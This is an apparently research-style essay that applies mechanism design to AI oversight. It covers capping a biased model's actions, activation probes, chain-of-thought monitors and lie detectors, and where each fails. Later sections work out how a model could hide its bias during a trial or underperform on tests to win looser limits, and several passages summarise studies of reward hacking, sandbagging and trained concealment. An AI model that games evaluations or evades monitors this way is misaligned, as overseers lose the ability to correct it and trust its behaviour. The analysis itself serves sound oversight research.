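A cap of 3/4 does well across a wide range of beliefs about the model's bias, so an overseer that uses it may have little to gain from knowing more. The worked example lets us calculate that gain exactly. Developers have also begun to measure similar gains in systems that monitor real models.

### One cap for an unknown bias

Suppose the overseer has a prior over the bias, which may be zero or positive. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best permission rule is then a single cap at

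cap = 1 − √(mean squared bias),

as long as no possible bias is above that cap. For a known bias the formula gives 1 − b, as before. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the mean squared bias is 0.05 and the best cap is 0.776. This is slightly stricter than 0.8, the best cap for a known bias of 0.2, because squaring gives the larger bias more weight.

An overseer can't do better by asking the model for its bias and offering a different set of permitted actions for each answer. Every model with a positive bias prefers a looser cap, so it would give whichever answer led to the loosest cap. More elaborate sets of permitted actions, such as ranges with gaps, don't help either.

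To prove this, Bergemann and colleagues start with any menu that gives models no incentive to misreport their bias. They replace each set of permitted actions on the menu with a cap that is worth as much to the model that picks it. This replacement never increases the overseer's loss. Models report truthfully only if the caps rise with bias, but the overseer wants caps that fall as bias rises. So some single cap is at least as good for the overseer as the whole menu.

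The proof assumes that any model can give any answer and that the permissions are deterministic. Under those conditions, useful knowledge of the bias must come from something other than the model's answer.

### What learning the bias is worth

With the best single cap, the overseer's average loss is

mean of b² − (2/3)·(mean of b²)^(3/2) − (2/3)·(mean of b³).

If the overseer learns the bias before it sets the cap, and no possible bias is above 1/2, its average loss is the mean of b² minus 4/3 of the mean of b³. Subtracting one from the other gives

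value of learning the bias = (2/3)·[mean of b³ − (mean of b²)^(3/2)].

The table applies this to three pairs of equally likely biases.

| Possible biases | Best single cap | Loss with that cap | Loss after learning the bias | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.776 | 0.0332 | 0.0313 | 6% |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.0639 | 0.0563 | 12% |
| 0 or 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.0539 | 0.0417 | 23% |

Most of the loss remains even with perfect knowledge, because the overseer can respond only by moving the cap. For example, if it knows the bias is 1/2, the best it can do is stop relying on the model.

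Learning the model's bias is worth at most 1/81, or about 0.012, on average, whatever the overseer's prior over biases between 0 and 1/2. This is because a cap of 2/3 never loses more than that compared with the best cap for the true bias. By comparison, an unbiased model is worth 1/12, or about 0.083, to an overseer that would otherwise have to act without one.

The percentages can still be large when a serious bias is unlikely. If there is a 5% chance of a bias of 1/2 and otherwise no bias, learning the bias lowers the loss from 0.0074 to 0.0042, which is a 44% reduction but an absolute reduction of only 0.003.

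Knowing the model helps an overseer more when the overseer's rules are cruder. Suppose the overseer can only give the model full freedom or not use it at all, and the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2. Full freedom loses 1/8 on average and not using the model loses 1/12, so an overseer that doesn't know the bias won't use the model. Learning the bias halves its average loss, from 1/12 to 1/24. An overseer that can also give the model partial freedom, by setting a cap, loses only 0.0539 on average before learning the bias, so it gains less from the same information.

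Imperfect information is much less useful than certainty. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, and a test identifies the correct value 90% of the time in either case. With this test, the overseer gets 61% of the gain from knowing the bias for certain. If the test is right 75% of the time, the overseer gets only 23%.

### A narrower range of biases

Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a small variance in the overseer's prior over the model's bias, as when a well-understood training process produces models with much the same bias each time. This is different from learning which bias a particular model has. Learning the bias never hurts the overseer on average, but switching to a training process with less varied results can leave the overseer worse off on average.

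A process that always produces a bias of 0.35 has the same average bias as one that produces 0.2 or 0.5 with equal odds. But the unpredictable process leads to a lower loss, 0.0639 rather than 0.0653, even though the overseer never learns which model it has. A model with a bias of 0.2 makes good use of the freedom below the cap, while the cap limits the damage from a model with a bias of 0.5.

For biases spread symmetrically around their average, a slightly narrower spread lowers the loss if the best cap is more than twice the average bias, and raises it if the cap is less than that. In the example just given, the cap is 0.619 and twice the average is 0.7, so a slightly narrower spread raises the loss. With biases of 0.1 or 0.3, the cap is 0.776 and twice the average is only 0.4, so the overseer benefits from predictability. A process that always produced a bias of 0.2 instead would lower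 the loss from 0.0332 to 0.0293, a bigger improvement than learning which of the two biases the model had.

None of this happens without a cap. The loss is then the squared average bias plus the variance, so a narrower spread always helps.

The cap also changes how alignment, meaning a low average bias, relates to interpretability. The two substitute for each other in setting the cap, because the cap depends only on the mean squared bias, which is the squared average plus the variance. An overseer that considers biases of 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely sets the same cap as one that is certain the bias is 0.224.

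However, alignment and certainty about the model's bias are complements in their value to the overseer. Removing a spread of 0.1 either way lowers the loss by only 0.0009 if the average bias is 0.3, but by 0.0039 if the average is 0.2. A better-aligned model gets a looser cap, so more of its actions depend on its actual bias, and the overseer gains more from being sure of that bias.

A developer should therefore choose its training process and its oversight together. Bergemann and colleagues consider a range of processes in which a lower average bias comes with a wider spread. A developer that planned to give the model full freedom would choose an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11. One that planned to use the best cap would accept a standard deviation of 0.20 to bring the average down to 0.28.

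### Detectors that read activations

Nobody can measure the bias of a real model on such a scale, so researchers instead measure how often a monitor detects particular behaviour and how much computing it needs. A monitor that reads only text can work on text from any model, but developers have to train a probe on the activations of the model it will monitor. Comparing the accuracy and computing needs of probes with those of text monitors therefore gives some idea of how much oversight gains from being tuned to a particular model.

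*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* makes this comparison for requests that could help a cyberattack. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash and prompted Gemini models to classify the same requests from their text. They tested both on kinds of requests that differed from those in the training data. The table gives error rates for the probe they selected and for Flash as a text monitor.

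| | Probe | Flash reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful requests built up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The researchers combined these and other results into one error rate, in which false alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as missed attacks. The probe's rate was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The probe was no more accurate overall, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the language model generates the activations anyway and the probe adds only a small calculation.

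Combining the two, with the probe deciding the clear cases and Flash the uncertain ones, worked better than using either alone. The error rate was lower than Flash's at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide enough that the ranking could change.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in a different area. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes successive systems for stopping users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. People hired to look for weaknesses tried to get past each one. The table compares the systems and gives their compute use relative to the oldest, which is set at 100.

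| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, from 150 to 3.5. The third system cut compute 5.4-fold without a probe, because most traffic skipped the compute-heavy classifier and the models were newer and more efficient. Adding the probe accounts for the remaining eightfold reduction.

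The evidence for better protection is weaker. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier system. At the earlier rate, they would have found only 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence about which system is safer. The newer system also refused slightly more real traffic.

A comparison on about 7,000 recorded exchanges gives a better reason to expect improved detection. At the same rate of false alarms, the probe was almost as good as a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two scores worked much better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two text classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's scores than a second text classifier's scores were. An overseer that adds checks needs them to be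 independent in this way, and panels of language models offer little such independence.

Probes also save time. In *MCAIR* (2026), which tests probes on AI agents, scoring takes less than a fifth of a millisecond once the system has captured the activations, while a call to a language model acting as judge takes one to three seconds. A probe can therefore run while the model is still working. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that activations often reveal reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, before the user has seen any text. This is a bigger advantage over judges that wait for a finished answer than over text classifiers like Anthropic's, which read the answer as the model writes it.

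Using less compute can itself improve detection if it lets a developer check everything. Anthropic's probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the text classifier. Google has deployed probes with Gemini, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists activation classifiers for cyber abuse among the safeguards it added with GPT-5.6. How well a probe handles cases unlike its training data limits how far a developer can rely on these savings.

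### Whether activations reveal more than the words

A probe may do well because it can reuse the representation of the conversation's meaning that the language model has already computed. These results therefore don't show that activations contain much information that the text lacks.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models. In the main task, a model read an online anecdote and chose one of two answers about whether its writer was in the wrong. The user had hinted at one answer, and the model gave that answer without writing out any reasoning. A monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

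Some monitors read the model's activations from the original conversation. Others read the same model's activations on an altered version, with the question paraphrased, the conversation packed into a single message, or an extra instruction added at the start. Oldfield and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each version. They scored each one by the chance that it would rank a case where the hint changed the answer above one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

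Monitors with the original activations scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while monitors that read the same words in a different format scored between 0.95 and 0.97. The original activations beat the best alternative for every model, but never by more than 0.014. The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the question changed what the model would have answered without the hint. In those cases, the wording of a transcript is a poor guide to what the model would do.

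The result suggests that knowing the exact computation behind an answer adds little, at least when there are only two possible answers. It doesn't show that another model could read the transcripts just as well, because every monitor in the study used the overseen model.

Other comparisons support this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several and concludes that access to a model's internals helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript is already enough to determine the answer. One comparison used AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours. Tools that questioned the models from outside found more of these behaviours than tools that examined their activations.

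### Monitors that read the reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning can improve detection much more, because the reasoning may contain evidence that is absent from the model's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which Astra did a task and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered a question about what Astra had done. The question might be whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had tried to cheat on a coding task.

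OpenAI let the monitor see only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that saw the reasoning scored substantially higher than those that saw only the actions and final output, and scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning. The difference was smaller for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning gave the monitor more evidence and whose actions gave it less.

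*Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) gives detection rates for older models that had a harmful side task and no instructions to hide it. Monitors that read only the reasoning caught 96% to 98% of cases, while monitors that read only the actions caught 8% to 20%. Reading the reasoning also took about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that language models process). GPT-4o mini, a small model, caught more by reading only the reasoning than the much stronger GPT-5 did by reading the actions, either alone or together with the reasoning.

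In the worked example, such a difference would decide whether a monitor was worth having. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2 and the monitor never flags an unbiased model. A monitor that catches 96% of biased models gives the overseer 89% of the gain from knowing the bias for certain, while one that catches 20% gives 9%. These percentages only illustrate the size of the difference, because real monitors do raise false alarms and pursuing a harmful side task once doesn't show that a model has a fixed bias.

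Reading a model's reasoning helps when its action doesn't show what produced it. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that this helped when an agent mentioned its side task in its reasoning but its tool use gave no sign of it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers from a small model that passes its input through the same layers repeatedly. In several examples, additional passes shortened the final answer so that it no longer explained how a cue in the question had affected it, although the reasoning still did.

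When the actions show what happened, reading the reasoning adds little. In *A False Average* (2026), a monitor that saw only actions missed one of 127 cases in which a coding agent cheated, though it also flagged between 8% and 26% of honest solutions. Reading the reasoning as well could have caught at most one more cheat, but it might have cleared some of the honest solutions.

A monitor also gains little if the reasoning doesn't mention the misconduct. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied models that had learned to cheat because their training rewarded the wrong thing. On tests of whether the reasoning revealed the cheating, no combination of model and task scored above 0.31 out of 1, and a much stronger monitor raised scores by only about 0.1 on average. Some of these models wrote answers up to three times longer than the stated limit while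 their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. The monitor read the reasoning and didn't flag them, but a word count would have.

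## How oversight fails when the knowledge is slightly wrong

No overseer knows a model exactly, so the value of oversight tuned to a model depends on how much small errors weaken it. In some schemes the benefit shrinks gradually as the error grows, while in others a tiny error removes it entirely.

The cap in the worked example fails gradually, because a model with a slightly larger bias picks slightly higher actions and reaches the cap in slightly more states. Suppose the overseer believes the bias is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8. If the bias is really 0.25, the overseer's loss is about 0.042, only 0.0006 more than with the best cap. If the bias is 0.3, the extra loss is 0.0027.

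A scheme can fail suddenly if it leaves an agent indifferent between what the designer wants and something much worse, because even a tiny error may then lead the agent to choose the worse option. The damage also depends on how many agents are close to switching. A seller who sets a price slightly too high loses few sales if buyers vary widely in what they would pay, but loses every sale if they would all pay the same amount.

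Optimal designs tend to leave agents indifferent between cooperating and not, because a designer maximizing its own payoff gives an agent only enough to secure its cooperation. A mechanism that uses the designer's knowledge more fully may leave less room for errors in that knowledge.

### A bet that stops being fair

In Carroll's side-bet auction, the winner pays its full reported value, and each buyer also bets 1 with the seller that the two reports will match. The bet is fair if the buyers share a value with probability 1/2, as the seller assumes. If the true probability is 0.49 and the buyers know it, an honest buyer earns nothing on the object and loses 0.02 on average on the bet. Lying is worse, because a liar is sure to lose the bet. Both buyers therefore stay away, and revenue falls from 7/12 to zero.

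An error in the other direction lowers revenue only slightly. If the true probability is 0.51, each buyer gains 0.02 on the bet, and revenue falls from 0.583 to 0.542.

The seller can protect itself by lowering the stake to 0.2 and paying each buyer 0.02 to take part. Both buyers will then join and report honestly as long as the chance of a shared value is at least 0.45. When that chance is 1/2, as assumed, revenue is 0.543, still well above the 0.417 from a plain second-price auction.

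But this payment covers an error in only one number. A buyer that learned the two values were independent would expect to lose the bet, so it would stay out or, if its value was high enough, join and understate that value.

### How much error peer scoring tolerates

Peer scoring can tolerate some error in what the overseer assumes about the model. In the code-review example of Bergemann and colleagues, the overseer assumes that a model that has found no flaw believes with probability 2/3 that its partner has found none either. If the model's true belief is q, an honest report scores 1/9 + 2q/3 on average and a false claim to have found a flaw scores 2q − 1, so lying scores higher only when q exceeds 5/6.

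The overseer expects one type of model to hold a belief of 2/3 and the other a belief of 1. With a quadratic score, a model does best to report the type whose expected belief is closest to its own. Each type therefore stays honest until its belief crosses the threshold of 5/6, halfway between the two.

A belief of 5/6 would be correct if 5/7 of the code (about 71%) were safe, but the overseer assumed that half was. If 70% is safe, honesty is still stable and always gives the right verdict. If 72% is safe, a model that has found no flaw and expects its partner to be honest does better by inventing a flaw. The models might then settle into lying only occasionally, which would do little harm this close to the threshold. Or they might settle into one always reporting a flaw and the other never doing so, which is possible whatever share of the code is safe. The overseer would then reject everything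 and be right 28% of the time.

Larger rewards would not help in this example, because they multiply both scores and leave the threshold at 5/6. The tolerance for error depends on how far apart the two types' beliefs are. If the overseer expected 0.80 from one type and 0.82 from the other, an error of just over 0.01 could make a model lie.

### Sellers with nearly correct models

A designer may know that its model of the agents is close to the truth but not know which part is wrong. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, showed that a seller in this position can suffer a large loss that does not shrink as its model improves.

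The working version, *Screening with an Approximate Type Space* (2010), contains an example, restated here in dollars. All buyers value a standard product at $100, and no version costs anything to make. Half the buyers want only the standard product. Each of the others has a need x, equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and would pay $100 + $40x for a version made exactly for it. A version's value to such a buyer falls by $80 times its distance from the buyer's need. The seller earns the most by offering every version, each priced at its full value to the buyer it suits. It then earns $100 per buyer from the first half and an average of $120 per buyer from the rest, or $110 per buyer overall.

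Now suppose the seller's model rounds every need to the nearest hundredth. A buyer with a need of 0.502 values the version for 0.50 at $119.92, but that version is priced at $120, so the buyer takes the standard product. Almost every other buyer does the same, because hardly anyone's need is an exact hundredth, and the seller earns $100. The seller would earn no more with a model accurate to a millionth, because the prices would still be slightly too high for almost everyone.

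An eight-cent error costs the seller $20 on this sale because the buyer switches to a much less profitable option. The loss would have been small if the buyer had switched to another tailored version at nearly the same price. In the simplest models of this kind, agents are tempted only by such neighbouring options. Madarász and Prat point out that when preferences are more complex, an optimal menu typically leaves some agents indifferent between options that are far apart.

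In their remedy, the seller keeps the menu and gives the buyer a fixed share of the profit on whatever it buys. With a share of 2%, the version tailored to a need of 0.50 costs $117.60 and the standard product costs $98. The buyer with a need of 0.502 now gains $2.32 from the tailored version and $2 from the standard one, so it buys the tailored one. Average revenue is about $107.30. If the model is accurate to a thousandth, a share of 0.5% raises average revenue to about $109.40.

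Taking $2 off every price would not work, because the buyer would still prefer the standard product. Madarász and Prat prove that if a seller starts from the menu that is best under its model, a price adjustment can make the loss vanish in general only if the discount rises with profit.

Their general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. Let ε be the greatest distance between a real buyer and its counterpart in the model, and K the fastest rate at which preferences change with distance. Scale the problem so that the greatest possible distance between buyers and the greatest possible profit are both 1. A larger profit share costs more on every sale but limits the damage when buyers switch. Balancing the two gives

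profit share = √(2Kε) and loss ≤ 4√(2Kε).

If K is 1 and ε is 0.0001, the seller gives up 1.4% of its profit, and its total loss is at most 5.7% of the greatest possible profit. If ε is 0.01, these figures rise to 14% and 57%. The limit on the total loss shrinks smoothly to zero as the model becomes more accurate, but halving it requires a model four times as accurate.

An overseer that sets rewards could similarly make the intended behaviour clearly better for the model than the alternatives, with the widest margin where the model's switching to an alternative would do the most harm.

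### When a little doubt removes a threat

Some mechanisms depend on everyone being sure of the facts. Carroll gives the example of a buyer and a seller who want to trade a good at 30 if its quality is high and at 20 if it is low. The good is worth 60 to the buyer if its quality is high and 40 if it is low. Both can see the quality, but a court cannot.

John Moore and Rafael Repullo proposed a solution in 1988. The buyer reports the quality, and the seller may challenge a report of low quality. After a challenge, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy the good for 55. If the quality is high, the buyer will accept that price, so the seller gains by challenging. The buyer foresees this and tells the truth.

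Now suppose each side has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging the quality. If a seller sees high quality but the buyer reports low quality, a seller who expects the buyer to be honest will conclude that one of them made a mistake. If high and low quality are equally common, and both sides are equally prone to error, the chance that the quality is high is exactly 1/2, however rare mistakes are. After a challenge, the buyer would reason the same way, value the good at 50 on average and refuse to pay 55. The seller doesn't challenge, because it would lose the sale. A buyer who sees high quality can therefore report low quality without being challenged.

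Such a small doubt has this effect because honest people almost never reach the point where the threat matters, and when they do, the most likely reason is a mistake. An overseer that relies on one model to challenge another's reports could face the same problem if most disagreements between the models came from honest errors.

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues proved in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that this weakness affects every multi-stage mechanism whose goal fails Maskin monotonicity, a condition a goal must meet if a single round of reports is to secure it. For any such mechanism, some arbitrarily small doubt about the facts adds an equilibrium with a bad outcome. A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), considers a narrower class of errors, on the grounds that people usually know their own preferences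 better than anyone else does.

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tests Moore and Repullo's mechanism in the laboratory, with and without slight uncertainty about the good's value. The mechanism failed to produce truth-telling in a substantial number of cases even when everyone knew the value, so uncertainty about the value cannot be the only reason it fails.

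### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

For detectors of deception in AI models, no formula gives the effect of a small error, so researchers have to measure it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute measured it with two kinds of lies. First, they prompted models to lie about trivia that the models could answer correctly. Second, they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to conceal something. One version acts on a belief that the user is a woman but denies having any such information. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning showed clear signs of the belief that its answer denied.

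Three of the detectors were trained separately for each model, so each was fitted to its model but not necessarily to the kind of lie it had to detect. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The ranking score is the chance that a detector rates a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 on both.

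| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking score, prompted lies | Ranking score, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe built from honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

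The first probe kept much of its ability to rank lies above honest answers, but its accuracy fell almost to chance because its alarm threshold no longer separated the two groups. The researchers had set that threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers would trigger it. A threshold can turn a gradual decline into a sudden failure, much as the seller's prices did. The overseer could reset the threshold, but to do so well, the overseer would need examples of the lies it was trying to catch.

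A badly set threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe of the first type caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

To find out why the detectors failed, the researchers also gave models the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, with no training. The "did you lie?" probe then had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused its decline. The other two detectors were near chance even on the prompted models, which suggests that they cannot detect this style of concealment, whether it is trained or prompted.

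The classifier failed even though *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) had reported that such a detector, trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 told when prompted, also worked on other models and on models trained to lie. A fourth detector, a GPT-5.5 Pro judge that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the researchers had chosen cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured the judge.

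Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of lies in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings, in which models contradicted facts they had stated elsewhere, denied abilities they had, or agreed with users' mistakes. Using half the types of lie, they then trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether they themselves had lied. The ranking score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help.

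The detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. Training on one kind of lie in which a model denied having an ability helped to detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This pattern resembles peer scoring more than the side bet, although in peer scoring the overseer can calculate the limit within which the method works. The detector works on cases close enough to its training examples and loses most of its advantage on cases further away.

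The form of an input can matter more than its length. Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini missed a smaller share of harmful requests in very long prompts than in short ones, but it missed a much larger share when users built up the request over several turns.

### Why the limit is hard to find

To measure how far they can trust a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. An apparent lie may be a trained reflex or part of a role, or it may be sincere if the prompt has changed what the model believes. Smith et al. told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen and found it very hard to make it drop that identity, so its statements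 about itself may not have been lies. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged most prompts from a common honesty test implausible, and often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them.

A test designed for one model can also mislabel another model's behavior. An early version of one dataset had users say they would build a bioweapon if the model answered a question correctly, and it counted wrong answers as deceptive. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which isn't really an attempt to deceive.

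Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of models with trained-in secrets and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many such models are based on Llama 3.3 70B. *Did you lie?* reports that even without the extra training, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confesses to things like hidden goals on 17% to 27% of questions. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their own labels after a second check. Bad labels may therefore make a detector look worse or better than it is.

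Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors built on simple lies work on strategic deception, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. They argue that overseers need evidence that the detectors work on strategic deception before taking costly steps, such as pausing a deployment, based on a detector's output.

### What a failed detector costs

The harm from a sudden failure depends on what the overseer does with the detector's results. Suppose the bias in the worked example is equally likely to be 0 or 1/2, and the overseer believes its detector identifies either case correctly 85% of the time. But on a new kind of model, the detector flags nothing. One overseer gives the model full freedom after a clean result and doesn't use it after a flag. Another updates its belief and sets the best cap, which is 0.81 after a clean result and 0.54 after a flag.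 The table gives their average losses.

| Rule | Detector works as believed | Detector flags nothing | Best choice without a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freedom or no use | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Cap | 0.048 | 0.062 | 0.054 |

When the detector fails, the first overseer's loss is 50% higher than it would be with no detector, and the second's is 14% higher. The second loses less because it never treats a clean result as proof, so its cap still blocks a biased model's highest actions.

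## Whether evidence supplied by the overseen party can be trusted

The errors considered so far were accidental. But an overseer often bases its beliefs about a model on that model's own behaviour, just as a seller often bases its prior on past bids from the people it will sell to. The model may then have a reason to behave differently in tests, as bidders have a reason to distort bids that affect future reserve prices.

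### Bidders who supply the prior

Tang and Zeng (2016), in *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, worked out how much a seller can lose this way. In their model, the seller announces that it will run Myerson's optimal auction and treat each bidder's past bids as the distribution of that bidder's values. Each bidder then chooses a distribution to imitate and always bids as if its values came from that distribution. Tang and Zeng study the equilibrium, where no bidder would gain by imitating a different distribution, and do not model the learning process that leads to it.

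Suppose two bidders have values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If both are honest, the seller earns 5/12 on average and each bidder makes an average profit of 1/12. Now suppose one of them always bids almost nothing. The seller concludes that this bidder's value is always tiny, and sells to the honest bidder only when that bidder's virtual value, 2v − 1, is positive, which happens half the time. Otherwise the low bidder gets the object almost for free. This raises the low bidder's average profit to 1/4 and cuts the seller's average revenue to 1/4.

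When both bidders imitate, neither goes that far. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids (1 + v)/4, so its bids are evenly spread between 1/4 and 1/2. The virtual value for that distribution is twice the bid, minus 1/2, which equals v/2. This is never negative, so the seller always sells the object. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, which averages 1/3. A second-price auction without a reserve also earns 1/3, so the seller gains nothing from the prior it has learned. Each bidder's average profit doubles to 1/6.

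The optimal auction has in effect become a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Winners in the optimal auction pay their virtual value on average. Suppose one bidder's virtual value is evenly spread between 0 and 1/2. If the other bidder has value v and presents a virtual value of r, it wins with probability 2r and makes an average profit of 2r(v − r), which is highest when r is v/2. A bidder in a first-price auction faces the same calculation, with its bid in place of r. Tang and Zeng prove that the two auctions are equivalent in this way for any number of bidders and any distributions of their values.

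Using the prior more sparingly doesn't help either. If the seller runs a second-price auction and uses the learned prior only to set a reserve, two uniform bidders who imitate only regular distributions can lower the reserve from 1/2 to 3/16, and revenue is again 1/3. When bidders' values come from the same distribution, drawing the reserve at random from a bidder's own past bids also earns the seller no more than setting no reserve. A bidder in a truthful prior-independent auction has no reason to imitate another distribution, because its past bids don't affect the rules.

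Bidders need a lot of discipline to sustain this strategy. A bidder with a value of 0.1 has to bid 0.275, and if it wins, it pays at least 0.25. Such bids lose money on their own and pay off only through their effect on the prior. The bidders also have to find the equilibrium, although Tang and Zeng suggest that they could learn it over time. Search advertisers get plenty of practice because the same ones bid repeatedly. *Private Data Manipulation in Optimal Sponsored Search Auction* (Deng, Lin and Xiao, 2020) extended the equivalence to search advertising auctions, which sell several slots at once.

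A seller that sets prices from past bids is much safer if each bidder supplies only a small part of the data. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues studied a seller that sets aside some of the highest past bids and chooses the reserve price that would have earned the most on the rest. If one bidder controls a fixed number of the bids and the others are honest, the amount that bidder can lower the price shrinks towards zero as the total number of bids grows. For distributions with a monotone hazard rate, the bound on this amount is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the total, so a hundred times as many bids make it about ten times smaller.

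An overseer can't rely less on evidence from the model by running more tests, because the model produces all the evidence about its own behaviour. Data on other models can help if they resemble this one and don't share its reasons for misleading the overseer.

### A trial period in the worked example

Suppose the overseer in the worked example starts with a trial in which the model can take any action. The overseer later learns which actions were right, estimates the model's bias as the average amount by which its actions exceeded them, and sets the cap at 1 minus that estimate. A model with a bias of 1/4 that acts on its preferences during the trial gets a cap of 3/4, which is the best cap for it.

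The model can get a looser cap by acting as if its bias of 1/4 were some smaller number s. If its loss is the squared distance between its action and the one it prefers, it then loses (1/4 − s)² per action in the trial and (1/4 + s)³/3 per action in deployment. Because the trial loss is the square of the understatement, a small understatement adds very little loss there, but it loosens the cap by its full amount. Some understatement therefore always reduces the model's total loss, however short the deployment.

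If the deployment has as many actions as the trial, the model does best to act as if its bias were about 0.16. If the deployment has at least eight times as many, the model does best to hide its bias completely. The overseer then sets the cap at 1 and loses 0.052 per action, compared with 0.042 under the right cap.

An overseer that expects some pretence can try to correct for it. But if the deployment is eight times as long as the trial, every model with a bias of 1/4 or more would show no bias during the trial, leaving the overseer nothing to correct. A longer trial helps because a model must give up more to keep up the pretence.

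### What a test of ability can prove

Ability differs from bias because a model can't show an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a model can pass for any less able model but not for a more able one, and they use this asymmetry to work out when tests of ability help an overseer.

In their example, a model's ability is the highest action it can take. The overseer knows how bias varies with ability but doesn't know how able the model is, so it caps the model's action based on a test score. A biased model always benefits from a looser cap, so if lower scores led to looser caps, an able model would deliberately score lower. Models therefore show their full ability only if the cap never gets stricter as the score rises.

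Suppose a weak model can take actions up to 0.8 and a strong one can take actions up to 1, and the overseer considers them equally likely. One model has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.4. The table gives the overseer's average loss, depending on which model has which bias.

| Rule | Strong model is less biased | Strong model is more biased |
|---|---|---|
| One cap for both, no test | 0.0468 | 0.0468 |
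| Cap set from the test score, taken at face value | 0.0417 | 0.0490 |
| Best cap for each model, ability known | 0.0417 | 0.0423 |

If the strong model is less biased than the weak one, the overseer prefers to cap the strong model at 0.9 and the weak model at 0.6. The strong model benefits from proving its ability on a test, because passing earns it the looser cap. The weak model would also benefit from the looser cap but can't pass, so the overseer does as well with the test as it would with full knowledge of the model.

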